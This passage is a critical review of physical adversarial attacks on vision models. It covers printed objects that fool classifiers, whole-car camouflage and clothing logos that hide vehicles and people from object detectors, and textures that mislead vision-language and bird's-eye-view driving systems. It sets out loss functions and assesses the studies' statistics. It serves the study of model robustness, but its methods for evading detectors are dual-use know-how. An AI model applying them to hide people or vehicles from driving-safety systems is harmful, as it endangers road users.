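Without errors, the patch with a range of 0.35 was as effective as the unrestricted one, but it lost much more of its effect at 20% error. An attacker who wants an inconspicuous texture therefore needs a more accurate printer. However, the simulated errors were random noise, and a real printer is more likely to shift whole areas of similar colour in the same direction.

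It is unclear how much the printability score and total variation penalties help. They remain common, and *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses both for printed patches. But the turtle and TT3D's printed objects were optimised without either penalty, so an attack can succeed physically without them.

Even with both penalties, the printed eyeglass frames worked unevenly. Three of the paper's authors wore frames meant to make two face-recognition networks identify them as particular other people. Digital versions of this attack succeeded every time on both networks. With printed frames, four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in only 16%. The conditions were easy, since the wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows.

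### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso", both labels chosen at random. They took 100 photographs of each object and classified the photographs with Inception-v3.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

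The baseball's other wrong labels, such as "coffee" and "bakery", were often similar to the target label. Counting any wrong label as a success raises the rates to 98% and 90%.

Athalye and colleagues also printed both objects with their original textures, which makes these results much more convincing. They report that the classifier labelled these unaltered prints correctly in 100% of a large number of photographs, whereas in the simulations it recognised unaltered objects in only 68.8% of renders. The attack, rather than poor printing or awkward angles, must therefore have caused nearly all the errors on the adversarial prints.

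A hundred photographs leave some statistical uncertainty. If each one were an independent random draw, the usual 95% interval for a share $p$ of $n$ photographs would be

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives intervals of 74% to 90% for the turtle and 49% to 69% for the baseball. The difference of 23 percentage points between them has an interval of about 11 to 35, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the turtle's 2% of correct labels, the formula would give an interval that includes negative values. The Wilson interval, which works better for small shares, is 0.6% to 7%.

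But the photographs weren't random draws. In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues say they avoid the word "random" because the viewpoints came from walking around the objects and moving them up and down. The intervals don't account for how the photographer moved. Suppose an object succeeds in 95% of photographs from the side and 50% from above. A photographer who takes 70% of the pictures from the side and the rest from above would measure 81.5%, while one who takes half from each direction would measure 72.5%.

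The paper's claims are also slightly stronger than its measurements. A caption describes the turtle as perturbed to classify as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the classifier did not label it a rifle in 18 of the 100 photographs. The paper also gives no simulated success rate for the two printed textures, so we can't tell how much the physical world weakened the attack. The simulated average of 83.4% came from other textures, which Athalye and colleagues optimised without the added lighting, colour errors and noise.

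### Twenty objects from TT3D

Huang and colleagues tested more objects. They printed 20 of their TT3D objects, ten optimised against ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121, after converting the colours from the neural radiance field into an ordinary UV texture. They used a J850 Digital Anatomy, a resin printer from Stratasys, which also made the printer that Elek and colleagues used.

They placed each object in front of three different backgrounds and circled it with a smartphone, leaving out the underside. Each circle took about 20 seconds, which at ten frames per second gave 200 frames for each object and background. Each rate for a surrogate in the table therefore covers 2,000 frames. The last row repeats the results for 100 digital objects in Nvdiffrast, the renderer used for the optimisation.

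| Setting | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Mean on ten others | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Mean on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 81.30% | 50.7% | 79.30% | 32.8% |
| Background 2 | 76.45% | 44.4% | 83.25% | 39.3% |
| Background 3 | 91.55% | 59.9% | 84.50% | 42.2% |
| Mean of the three | 83.1% | 51.6% | 82.4% | 38.1% |
| Digital renders | 88.98% | 65.4% | 96.74% | 51.1% |

These are good results for a targeted attack, particularly since the optimisation used only white backgrounds. The lack of a test on unaltered prints matters little for targeted rates.

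### Why 2,000 frames are not 2,000 trials

The camera turns just 1.8° between frames, and neighbouring frames share the same background and light and show almost the same view. If one of them misleads the classifier, the next probably will too. The margin of error on the 81.30% for the first background is therefore probably wider than the 1.7 percentage points it would be if the frames were independent.

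The effect on the margin can be large. In a simple model where successive frames have a correlation $\rho$ that fades steadily with distance, $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, 200 frames are worth about 11, and the margin for ten objects grows from 1.7 to 7.4 points. Filming at 60 frames per second instead of ten would give six times as many frames and hardly any new information.

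A more serious limit is that TT3D was tested on only ten objects per surrogate, a small sample for predicting how well it works on a new object. Success varied widely between objects in the EOT simulations, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. If TT3D's printed objects vary as much, the average over ten has a margin of error of about 13 points, however many frames the video contains.

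Comparing backgrounds is somewhat safer because the same objects appear in front of each. But the camera's path and the lighting may have differed between videos, which could have contributed to ResNet-101's 15-point difference between the second and third backgrounds.

### Printed objects and unfamiliar classifiers

Printing and photographing the objects lowered the averages on the ten other classifiers by about 14 percentage points for objects made against ResNet-101 and 13 for those made against DenseNet-121. Rendering the digital objects in Blender lowered the averages by about as much, to 47.9% and 35.3%. This comparison is rough because it uses ten printed objects but up to 100 digital ones. If the printed objects happened to be easier than average, the true drop is larger.

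The loss varied widely between classifiers. For textures made against ResNet-101, the average success rate over the three backgrounds was 77.6% on ResNet-152 and 67.9% on the transformer Swin-B, both within two points of the digital results. It dropped from 58.71% to 29.9% on EfficientNet-B0 and from 58.29% to 27.4% on VGG-16. With only ten objects, an object that fails completely on a classifier takes ten points off the success rate for that classifier, so a few objects could account for much of this variation.

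Changing the background also affected some unfamiliar classifiers more than it affected the surrogate. ResNet-50 gave the target label in 42.35% of frames with the second background and 84.70% with the third. MobileNet-v2 showed the opposite pattern, with 59.65% for the second and 36.60% for the third. Testing with only one background could therefore greatly overstate or understate a printed object's transferability.

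### Cameras, lights and newer models

The physical tests cover few objects and few deliberate changes of light or camera.

| Test | Printed items | Images | Camera movement | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Eyeglass frames for three people | 30 to 50 per session | None, only slight pose changes | One room without exterior windows |
| Athalye and colleagues | Two objects | 100 per object | Around, above and below | Example photographs in very different light |
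| Huang and colleagues | 20 objects | 200 per object and background | One circle per video | Not a separate test condition |

The classifier labelled all three example photographs of the turtle "rifle", even though they were taken in different light. The effect can therefore survive changes in lighting, but these examples don't show how often it does. To measure that, a tester would have to photograph the same object from the same positions under several lamps, then repeat the series with different cameras.

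Some more recent physical tests on image classifiers change the light on an object instead of its surface. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) shone a coloured triangle of light onto scenes through a cutout and a plastic sheet. The light misled several versions of CLIP. In one scene, it changed a captioning model's output from "a bowl on a shelf" to "a coffee table with a built-in sink". As in the earlier tests, the success rate is a share of video frames, which are not independent of one another.

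*VIPA* (2026) projects a computed pattern onto an object and tests it from camera positions that the optimisation didn't use. It recovers these positions with COLMAP, a program that reconstructs camera positions and 3D structure from overlapping photographs. Doing the same for printed objects would replace descriptions like "walking around" with a map of where each picture was taken. The tests cover only the front half of the scene, because a projector can only light the side that faces it.

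These attacks avoid the colour errors and blur that a printer adds, so they can't show how well a printed texture would work against the same models. *Tex3D* addresses the step from renders to real objects, still using EOT, but it attacks robot control models instead.

A new test on current classifiers would also need unaltered prints as a control. *Classifying Novel 3D-Printed Objects without Retraining* (2026) photographed 100 ordinary 3D-printed objects and found that pretrained vision models often struggled to classify them. Other unaltered prints therefore might not match the perfect accuracy of the unaltered turtle and baseball.

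## How do textures hide cars and people from object detectors?

To hide a car from a detector, an attacker needs a texture that stops the detector from reporting a car in that place. The detector can output nothing, whereas a classifier always outputs some label, so fooling a classifier means replacing the right label with a wrong one, such as "rifle". Hiding the car is difficult because a detector makes thousands of predictions per image, and one correct prediction is enough to find the car.

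### From a wrong label to a missing box

For every candidate box, a detector such as YOLOv3 outputs

$$b = (b_x,\, b_y,\, b_w,\, b_h,\, b_{\text{obj}},\, b_{\text{cls}}),$$

which are the box's centre, width and height, the confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for each class. For an image of 416 × 416 pixels, YOLOv3 produces 10,647 boxes, most of them with a confidence near zero. The detector drops the boxes below a confidence threshold. Where the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the best one.

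The object therefore disappears only if every box on it falls below the threshold. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* minimises the highest confidence among the boxes that contain the person,

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \max_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the confidence of box $i$. With three boxes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the gradient comes only from the first until it drops below 0.8, and then the second box takes over. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* uses a smoother version,

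$$L_{\text{det}} = \Big(\log \sum_i e^{s_i}\Big)^2,$$

which divides the gradient between the same three boxes in shares of 41%, 37% and 22%. The sum covers every box that overlaps the car enough, whatever its class. This matters because a car that the detector relabels "truck" is still an obstacle to a driving system.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5. Many tests count a car as found only if the IoU is above 0.5, so an attack can succeed by shifting the box, even if the detector still reports an object there.

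### FCA: paint on the whole car

Earlier vehicle camouflage often covered only part of the car. DAS (2021) painted the roof, bonnet and doors, so little of the pattern was visible from angles that mostly hid those parts. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2021) painted the whole car except the glass, tyres and lights.

They started from images of a car in CARLA, an open driving simulator built on Unreal Engine. From these they made hybrid images like the ones *Tex3D* later used for robots, with a segmentation network supplying the mask and the Neural Mesh Renderer drawing the painted car. The loss against the surrogate, YOLOv3, was

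$$L = 0.05\, L_{\text{iou}} + L_{\text{obj}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{smooth}}.$$

The first three terms lower the predicted box's overlap with the car, the confidence that the box contains an object, and the probability of the class "car". The last term is a smoothness penalty like the one for textures in *MeshAdv*.

The table shows how often other detectors still correctly detected the car in 3,000 test images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. DAS-full is Wang and colleagues' extension of DAS to the whole car.

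| Detector | Original | DAS | DAS-full | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.07% | 72.58% | 60.52% | 32.07% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.04% | 62.11% | 51.43% | 34.00% |
| SSD | 81.54% | 68.81% | 49.93% | 28.67% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.24% | 70.21% | 52.07% | 30.80% |

Covering the whole car accounts for less than half of FCA's advantage over DAS. Extending DAS to the whole car lowered the average from 68% to 53%, and FCA's other changes lowered it further to 31%. Wang and colleagues credit their loss function, since DAS was designed mainly for classifiers.

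The objectness term of the loss alone hid the car from YOLOv5 in only 46.16% of cases, compared with 82.83% for the class term and 90.96% for the overlap term. But the overlap term's success rate fell to 55.84% on Faster R-CNN, and the three terms together gave the best results across detectors. Adding the smoothness term lowered the success rate by about one percentage point.

These success rates are inconsistent with the table above. If YOLOv5 found 92.07% of the original cars and 32.07% of the painted ones, the attack can have hidden at most 74% of the cars YOLOv5 originally found. The reported success rate for the full loss is 87.67%. The two measures must use different images or criteria, so it is safer not to combine them.

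### Distance, occlusion and surroundings

A detector has to find a car at whatever size it appears, whereas a classifier often receives an image with the object filling much of the frame. A car 40 m away covers a sixty-fourth of the image area it covers at 5 m. *Adv3D* (2023), an attack on 3D object detection in driving scenes, worked better on near vehicles than on far ones and suggests that success is proportional to the area of the rendered pattern.

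Wang and colleagues tested FCA against YOLOv5 at six distances, using renders on a plain background. For each distance, the table gives the mean success rate over eight sectors around the car.

| Distance (renderer's units) | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.5% | 99.2% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 88.4% | 98.4% |

The recovery in success rate beyond a distance of 10 is probably misleading. The rate counts only cars that the detector found before the attack, and it found fewer at long range. In one sector at a distance of 15, the rate was 80.85%. With 90 images per sector, the only possible count is 38 successes out of 47, so YOLOv5 had missed almost half of the unpainted cars. It probably detected many of the others with low confidence, which would have made them easy to hide.

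Occlusion has a similar double effect, because an obstacle hides part of both the pattern and the car. At a distance of 5, FCA's success rate was 62% when something covered up to 30% of the car's body, 79% when it covered 30% to 70%, and 73% when it covered more. All three are below the 91% for an unobstructed car. The attack succeeded least often under light cover, possibly because most of the car's recognisable shape stayed visible.

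The surroundings help the detector separate the car from the background. A texture can't change the road, the shadow under the car, or the wheels and windows that FCA leaves unpainted, so it has to outweigh these cues in every setting. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (2025) argues that earlier camouflage often failed from some views because the backgrounds in the training images varied too little.

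### Learned renderers, other car shapes and weather

FCA drew its painted car with a renderer that had much simpler lighting than CARLA's. To reduce this difference, later attacks trained a network to imitate the simulator. CAMOU had already trained one network in 2018 to imitate both the rendering and the detector's response. DTA (2022) trains its network to imitate only the rendering, so the attacker can use the detector's own gradients.

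To build a learned renderer, the attacker has the simulator draw a car in the same place with many different colours. A network $R_\phi$ then learns to predict each result from a reference image $I_0$ and the new texture $T$:

$$\min_\phi \; \sum_T \lVert R_\phi(I_0, T) - R_{\text{sim}}(T) \rVert^2.$$

The reference image already contains the simulator's shadows and reflections, so the network mainly has to learn how new colours look under them. After training, $\phi$ stays fixed and the attacker passes gradients through $R_\phi$ to the texture. The attack may exploit the network's mistakes, so the attacker has to test the finished texture in the real simulator.

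A texture for one car may not fit another. According to Hull and colleagues, FCA painted an Audi e-tron and DTA a Tesla Model 3. ACTIVE (2023) uses tri-planar mapping, which needs no UV map of the particular car. It projects the pattern onto the surface along three axes. In the common form of this technique, a point $(x, y, z)$ with surface normal $n$ receives the colour

$$c = \frac{|n_x|\, T(y, z) + |n_y|\, T(x, z) + |n_z|\, T(x, y)}{|n_x| + |n_y| + |n_z|}.$$

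A flat roof gets its colour almost entirely from the top projection, and a door gets its colour from the side projection. The same pattern therefore fits a saloon or a van without manual work. But on sloping surfaces such as a windscreen pillar, the formula blends two or three projections, which can blur the pattern.

RAUCA (2024) accounts for light and weather. Hull and colleagues say its main addition is an encoder-decoder network that extracts features of the environment and adds them to the rendering. An attack can then optimise the texture for how it looks in fog or low sun, for example, as well as in neutral light.

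It is hard to tell how much each of these ideas helps, because every new attack also changed other parts of the method. *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-ran several of the earlier attacks alongside its own and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far each lowered the detector's confidence. ACTIVE was the strongest of these earlier attacks, scoring 1.38, while the paper's own attack scored 3.56.

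### Cars made of Gaussian splats

The attacks so far need a mesh of the car and usually a simulator. The 2025 paper on camouflage through Gaussian splatting points out that both take time to obtain and differ from the real world. With splatting, an attacker can instead reconstruct the car from photographs and optimise the reconstruction directly. The paper's supplement extends the attack to infrared detection and to objects other than vehicles.

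In 3DGAA, Zhang and colleagues optimise all 14 adjustable numbers of each splat to lower the detector's average confidence over many views: three for position, four for rotation, three for size, three for colour and one for opacity. They remove stray splats, smooth the sizes of neighbouring ones, and add noise, colour changes, shadows and random obstacles to the rendered images.

The main result is a drop in mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects and false alarms over all confidence thresholds, from 87.21% to 7.38%. Four of the earlier attacks left mAP between 33.56% and 47.44% in the same test. The 7.38% figure comes from rendered views, although it appears in the abstract right after the tests on miniature cars. The drop on printed cars was smaller.

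Such a strong effect may not require changing the shape. Zhang and colleagues found that altering only position and size lowered the detector's confidence fastest, but altering only colour and opacity eventually worked as well or better. As printed, their penalty on shape changes fails to discourage rotation, because its rotation term is the length of a product of two quaternions (each a set of four numbers describing a rotation), and that length is always 1 for proper rotations.

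Zhang and colleagues' claim that their textures look realistic is less well supported than their claim that the attack is strong. They report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.5 after filtering. If this is in decibels, the usual unit, it would mean a root-mean-square change of 94% of the brightness range, almost the difference between black and white. TT3D's value at its normal setting was 27.96. Either Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio in an unusual way or their images differ enormously from the originals, so the figure doesn't support the claim that the object looks natural.

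Gaussian splats also permit an attack that no painted car could reproduce, because a splat can store a different colour for each viewing direction. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to hide several textures in one car, so that it becomes adversarial only from chosen viewpoints. The paper also alters splats directly by projected gradient descent to mislead Faster R-CNN. *ComplicitSplat* develops the viewpoint-dependent attack into a black-box one that needs neither the victim model nor the scene's original photographs. In both papers the attacker tampers with a digital scene, such as one that a company uses to test a driving system, so the results provide little evidence about paint on a real car.

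### Optimising against several detectors

A texture can fool YOLOv3 and related detectors but fail on one with a different design. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (May 2026) reports this pattern for FCA and DAS, and for its own method when it uses only one surrogate detector. Averaging over more detectors doesn't always solve the problem. TACO, an earlier attack, originally combined several YOLO models. When the 2026 study tested it with a more varied set of detectors, it still transferred less well than HTCA, a strong attack that uses a single surrogate.

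The likely cause is conflict between the gradients. Suppose the texture has two values, and the change that best lowers the detector's score is $(2, 0)$ for the first detector and $(-1, 1)$ for the second. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A small step in this direction lowers the first score at a rate of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ but doesn't lower the second, because $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$.

To avoid this, the framework puts the gradients into a matrix $G$, one per column, and multiplies it by

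$$B = \sqrt{\bar\lambda}\,(G^{\top} G)^{-1/2},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the mean eigenvalue of $G^{\top}G$. The new gradients are perpendicular to each other and equally long. In the example they become about $(1.64, 0.55)$ and $(-0.55, 1.64)$, with an average of $(0.55, 1.10)$. A step in this direction lowers the first score at a rate of 1.10 and the second at 0.55.

The formula also makes similar surrogates a poor choice. If two gradients are nearly identical, making them perpendicular greatly enlarges the small difference between them, which may be mostly noise. Selection therefore starts with the two detectors whose gradients are least alike, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. This gave YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. A fifth detector, RTMDet, added very little.

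The method handles each block of 16 × 16 texels separately, because two detectors may agree about the roof but disagree about the doors. Treating the whole texture as one block lowered the attack's success rate on the surrogate detectors from 76.81% to 62.90%. The method also adds a feature loss to the detection loss. The feature loss reduces the average response to the car in the detector's intermediate layers, and how much that response varies across the car, so that no part stands out.

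The next table shows the share of cases in which the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. The simulated tests used CARLA, at distances of 5 to 40 m and in four kinds of light.

| Version | Surrogates | Convolutional detectors | Transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Without detection loss | 40.71% | 41.68% | 46.95% |
| Without feature loss | 57.91% | 68.75% | 64.93% |
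| Without smoothness loss | 63.67% | 67.90% | 66.45% |

The attack appears to work better on unfamiliar detectors than on its surrogates, but the two groups contain different models, and the surrogates may simply be harder to fool. Smoothness made FCA about one point less effective, but it makes this attack 13 to 14 points more effective. One possible reason is the longer camera distances, since fine patterns are the first details lost at a distance.

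The study also found that most earlier attacks weaken when a low camera faces the car's side, where unpainted windows and wheels take up more of the view. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that their method, 3DGAA, did best from the side and slightly worse from the front. The difference may arise because 3DGAA can alter every splat on the car, including those on the windows and wheels.

The texture optimised on an SUV also misled detectors in examples with a sports car and a minibus. Transferring it required a new UV mapping but no further optimisation.

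### People and clothing

A car keeps its shape while it moves, but a person walks, turns and bends, so the attacker has to average over body poses as well as camera positions. Clothing also folds, which hides strips of the pattern and brings distant parts of it together.

*Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* put a letter-shaped pattern on the clothes of three 3D human models. The table shows how often each of two detectors missed the person when the camera stayed at one angle and when it moved through 21 angles in one-degree steps. Without the pattern, both detectors missed the person in about 1% of images.

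| Detector and logo | One angle | 21 angles |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, letter H | 86% | 88% |
| YOLOv3, letter H | 91% | 74% |
| YOLOv2, letter G | 79% | 67% |
| YOLOv3, letter G | 60% | 41% |

For comparison, the study optimised a flat patch with an earlier method, cut it to the shape of the logo and placed it on the same clothes. This patch failed even when viewed from straight ahead, because the surface of the clothes distorted it. The result is good evidence that optimising through the mesh helps, though the flat patch was not designed for curved cloth.

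The effect depended strongly on the body. A logo optimised on two of the models hid the third, a woman, in 40% of images on average. Logos optimised against YOLOv2 also had success rates of 42% on SSD and 46% on Faster R-CNN, averaged over angles up to 50° either way. These two figures are surprisingly high, since success on YOLOv2 fell towards zero outside the central 20°. The study doesn't report how often SSD and Faster R-CNN missed people without the logo, so ordinary misses may account for part of both figures. All the tests were in simulation.

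Later work covers more of the body. Hull and colleagues describe an attack by Maesumi and colleagues (2021) that optimises clothing textures on SMPL, a model of the human body with adjustable shape and pose. The attack also divides the mesh into smaller faces so that the texture can hold more detail. AdvCaT (2023) also optimises clothing textures on 3D human models. But a body model alone doesn't account for folds, because loose fabric moves partly independently of the body. An adversarial T-shirt from 2019 accounted for how cloth deforms, but only for a fixed camera view, according to the logo study.

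### Model cars and newer detectors

Most tests of printed textures on vehicles have used small model vehicles. Wang and colleagues printed the FCA texture on paper, stuck it to a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions and three distances in three settings. Zhang and colleagues tested 3D-printed miniature cars by day and night, indoors and outdoors, and included FCA for comparison. The table shows how often each detector found the car. Zhang and colleagues label their figures average precision, but all are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each is the share of 240 photographs in which the detector found the car.

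| Test and texture | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang: original | 100% | 78.47% | 88.89% | 96.53% |
| Wang: FCA | 65.28% | 29.17% | 24.31% | 29.17% |
| Zhang: original | 93.75% | 84.17% | 96.25% | 94.58% |
| Zhang: random pattern | 80.00% | 76.25% | 87.50% | 82.50% |
| Zhang: FCA | 60.83% | 48.33% | 62.92% | 67.92% |
| Zhang: 3DGAA | 32.08% | 17.92% | 35.83% | 34.58% |

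(Wang and colleagues' text swaps their results for SSD and Faster R-CNN. The figures here follow their table.)

With FCA's texture, Faster R-CNN found the car in 24% of photographs in one study and 63% in the other. Differences in the car, the printing, the light and the re-implementation could all contribute to this gap. Ranking attacks by numbers from different papers is therefore unreliable.

The random pattern is a useful control that most of these studies lack. It lowered detection by 8 to 14 points without any optimisation, so part of every camouflage's effect may come simply from the car looking odd. 3DGAA lowered detection far more. In example photographs, a version of it optimised without simulated noise, shadows and colour changes only slightly lowered the detector's confidence.

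*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* used a factory-made 1:18 model car with the texture printed on matt film. The attack success rate was 65.71% on the surrogates, 72.76% on convolutional detectors and 70.63% on transformers, about ten points lower than in CARLA. This drop is fairly small, but matt film avoids the glossy reflections of car paint. None of these three tests used a full-size car, and a small model can only approximate its paint, curved panels and outdoor lighting.

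FCA was tested on models up to YOLOv5, but later attacks have been tested on newer detectors. The 2026 framework also covers several transformer detectors. In one test, a texture optimised against only Swin-T and YOLOv3 lowered average precision on a version of DINO, a transformer detector, from 80.67% to 16.56%. Objects that 3DGAA optimised against Faster R-CNN greatly lowered YOLOv8's confidence. But YOLOv8 dates from 2023, and these results don't show how well the textures would work on detectors released since then.

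## Do the textures carry over to other vision tasks and to robots?

A detector, a caption model and a robot's control model may all receive images of the same object, but an attacker usually optimises the texture against only one of them. A claim that an attack works on several tasks can mean two things. In cross-task transfer, a texture made for one task, such as classification, also misleads a model that does another. In re-optimisation, the attacker keeps the method (a renderer, EOT and a loss) but optimises a new texture against the new model.

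Cross-task transfer is a stronger result than re-optimisation because the attacker needs no access to the new model. Re-optimisation requires only a suitable loss and a way to pass gradients through the model, so its success is less surprising. For example, Xiao and colleagues made YOLOv3 miss a desk by altering its shape, but they computed the alteration against YOLOv3 itself.

Adversarial textures are rarely tested on tasks they weren't optimised for. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* compares eight attacks on 3D objects and marks only two, ACTIVE and its own method TT3D, as tested in this way. ACTIVE's camouflage against detectors was also tested on segmentation, the task of outlining objects pixel by pixel.

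### Classifier textures on a detector and a caption model

Huang and colleagues optimised their TT3D objects against classifiers, then tested renders of them on two other kinds of model. Grounding DINO (2023), a zero-shot detector, draws boxes around the regions of an image that match given words. BLIP (2022) writes a short caption for an image. All the renders had a plain white background.

The attack succeeded on 76.94% of images with Grounding DINO and 32.33% with BLIP, but this doesn't show that caption models are harder to mislead, because success was defined differently for each model. Grounding DINO had to find the target label with a score above 0.5. It receives that label as part of its input and only has to match it to the image. BLIP's caption had to include the target label, so the model had to produce the word itself. If the target is "rifle" and the caption is "a toy gun", the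 attack counts as a failure even though the texture changed the output.

A clean baseline matters more for the detector than for BLIP. BLIP would seldom write "stove" for an unaltered loaf of bread, but a detector given only the word "stove" and an image of one object on white may draw a box around the object because nothing else could match. The 76.94% is hard to interpret without the rate for unaltered objects given the same words.

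The caption test covered three random views of each of 100 objects, so 32.33% is 97 of 300 captions. Views of the same object are not independent, so the margin of error is somewhere between 5 points (if all 300 captions counted as independent) and 9 points (if each object counted only once).

Shared image features could explain why a classifier's texture works on these models at all. An image model typically turns a picture into a list of numbers $f$, its features, and a later part of the model uses them for the task. A simple classifier gives the target a score of $w \cdot f$, where $w$ is a list of weights for that label. A zero-shot detector compares the features with an encoding $e$ of the word, which gives $e \cdot f$. If both models had the same features, and the texture moved them a distance $s$ along $w$, the scores would rise by

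$$w \cdot \Delta f = s \qquad \text{and} \qquad e \cdot \Delta f = s \cos\theta,$$

where $w$ and $e$ have length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between them. At 60°, the detector's score would rise half as much as the classifier's. At 90°, the texture would have no effect on the detector.

Grounding DINO and BLIP may share some features with classifiers that TT3D already misleads, because their image encoders have similar architectures. Grounding DINO's encoder is a Swin transformer, like Swin-B, and BLIP's is a vision transformer, like ViT-B/16. A simpler explanation is that some of the textures visibly contain parts of the target object. Asking people to caption the same renders would help distinguish between the two explanations.

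### A vision-language model for driving

More recently, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Dolphins, a model that answers questions about driving scenes in words. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, they painted a simulated car and checked whether Dolphins then gave wrong answers about what is in the scene (perception), what will happen next (prediction) and what the driver should do (planning).

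Their method, UCA, is a case of re-optimisation. Its loss compares the features that Dolphins computes for the original car with those for the painted one:

$$L_d = \sum_l \frac{\alpha_l}{|Z_l|} \sum_{i \in Z_l} \cos\big(F_l(I)_i,\ F_l(I^{\text{adv}})_i\big).$$

Here $F_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is the layer's weight. The set $Z_l$ contains the features whose similarity has already dropped below a threshold, so the attack concentrates on the features that respond to the paint. The layers come from the image encoder and the projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. The loss includes neither the question nor the answer, so the attacker doesn't need a separate texture for each question.

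The table shows success rates for UCA and for earlier attacks. DGA is a flat patch, and the others cover the car. The means are calculated from the three columns. (Kong and colleagues print a mean of 22% for DAS, which doesn't match its three rates.)

| Attack | Planning | Prediction | Perception | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FCA | 26% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| DAS | 36% | 16% | 5% | 19% |
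| DGA | 28% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% | 24% |
| UCA | 78% | 56% | 28% | 54% |

The earlier textures' rates of 18% to 24% show fairly low cross-task transfer if these were the textures made for detectors. If Kong and colleagues recomputed them against Dolphins, the table compares loss functions instead. Nearly all the rates are even numbers, which suggests that each is based on about 50 cases and has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

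The transfer looks even weaker on a second measure, in which a language model rated the answers from 0 to 10, with the answers for the original car set at 10. The average was 8.2 for a random pattern, 8.4 for FCA and 4.3 for UCA, so FCA's texture lowered the rating no more than a random one. Word overlap with the original answers was also nearly the same for FCA and the random pattern. UCA's advantage holds on every measure. However, Dolphins is a specialised model from 2023, and neither this test nor the one with BLIP shows how current general-purpose vision-language models would respond.

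### One object, several cameras

The camouflage in the previous section had to mislead a detector that receives one image at a time. Many driving systems instead combine images from six cameras around the car into a single map seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), and place 3D boxes in it. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) optimises an object against such detectors. An earlier version of the paper calls this object the Meeseeks Mesh. The attacker places it beside the car that is to be hidden, instead of painting the car. By default, the object is a cylinder 2 m tall with a radius of 0.3 m.

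A real object has one position and one surface, so Li and colleagues render a single mesh into every camera instead of placing a separate sticker in each image. They use each camera's position, orientation and lens parameters to calculate where the mesh appears in that camera's image. The texture's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the cameras, so a texel visible in two cameras is optimised for both. Some of the detectors also use earlier frames, and the object stays in the same place while the car carrying the cameras moves past it.

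Other vehicles may be in front of the object. The method first checks whether a vehicle overlaps the object in the image, then whether, seen from above, the vehicle is in the wedge between the camera and the object. If both are true, it cuts the vehicle's outline out of the rendered object. Comparing distances alone could give the wrong result, because a vehicle can be closer to the camera without blocking the view.

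Li and colleagues optimised the object's shape and colour separately against the detector BEVDet to find out what makes the object effective. The score in the table is the nuScenes detection score, named after the driving dataset used in the test. Half of it is mean average precision, and the other half measures errors in properties such as position, size and orientation.

| Scene | Detection score |
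|---|---|
| No added object | 0.394 |
| Unoptimised object | 0.358 |
| Optimised geometry | 0.351 |
| Optimised colour | 0.214 |
| Optimised geometry and colour | 0.210 |

The unoptimised object, which serves as a control, causes about a fifth of the total drop, presumably because it covers parts of the scene and looks unfamiliar. Optimising its colour accounts for nearly all the rest. Optimising only the geometry hardly increased the drop, although vertices could move by up to 0.1 m, a third of the cylinder's radius. In *MeshAdv*, altered shapes were as effective as altered textures, but each shape had to work from only one view, whereas this object has to work in thousands of scenes.

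These figures overstate the effect one object would have on a real street. Li and colleagues tested with 15 objects, and the runs in the table omit the occlusion step, so some objects appear in front of vehicles that should hide them. With occlusion, optimisation lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.268, a drop of 0.105 instead of 0.148. In another test without occlusion, with objects placed at random, one object lowered the score from 0.387 to 0.343, and ten lowered it from 0.320 to 0.130.

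The attack also worked better on cars farther from the cameras, hiding or displacing 37% of cars within 20 m and 93% of those between 40 and 60 m. Detectors probably detect distant cars with low confidence even without the attack, as in the FCA tests, so a small disturbance is enough.

The attack transferred only partly to a different detector. An object optimised against BEVDet lowered the score of BEVFormer, a transformer-based detector, from 0.459 to 0.405, while one optimised against BEVFormer itself lowered it to 0.288.

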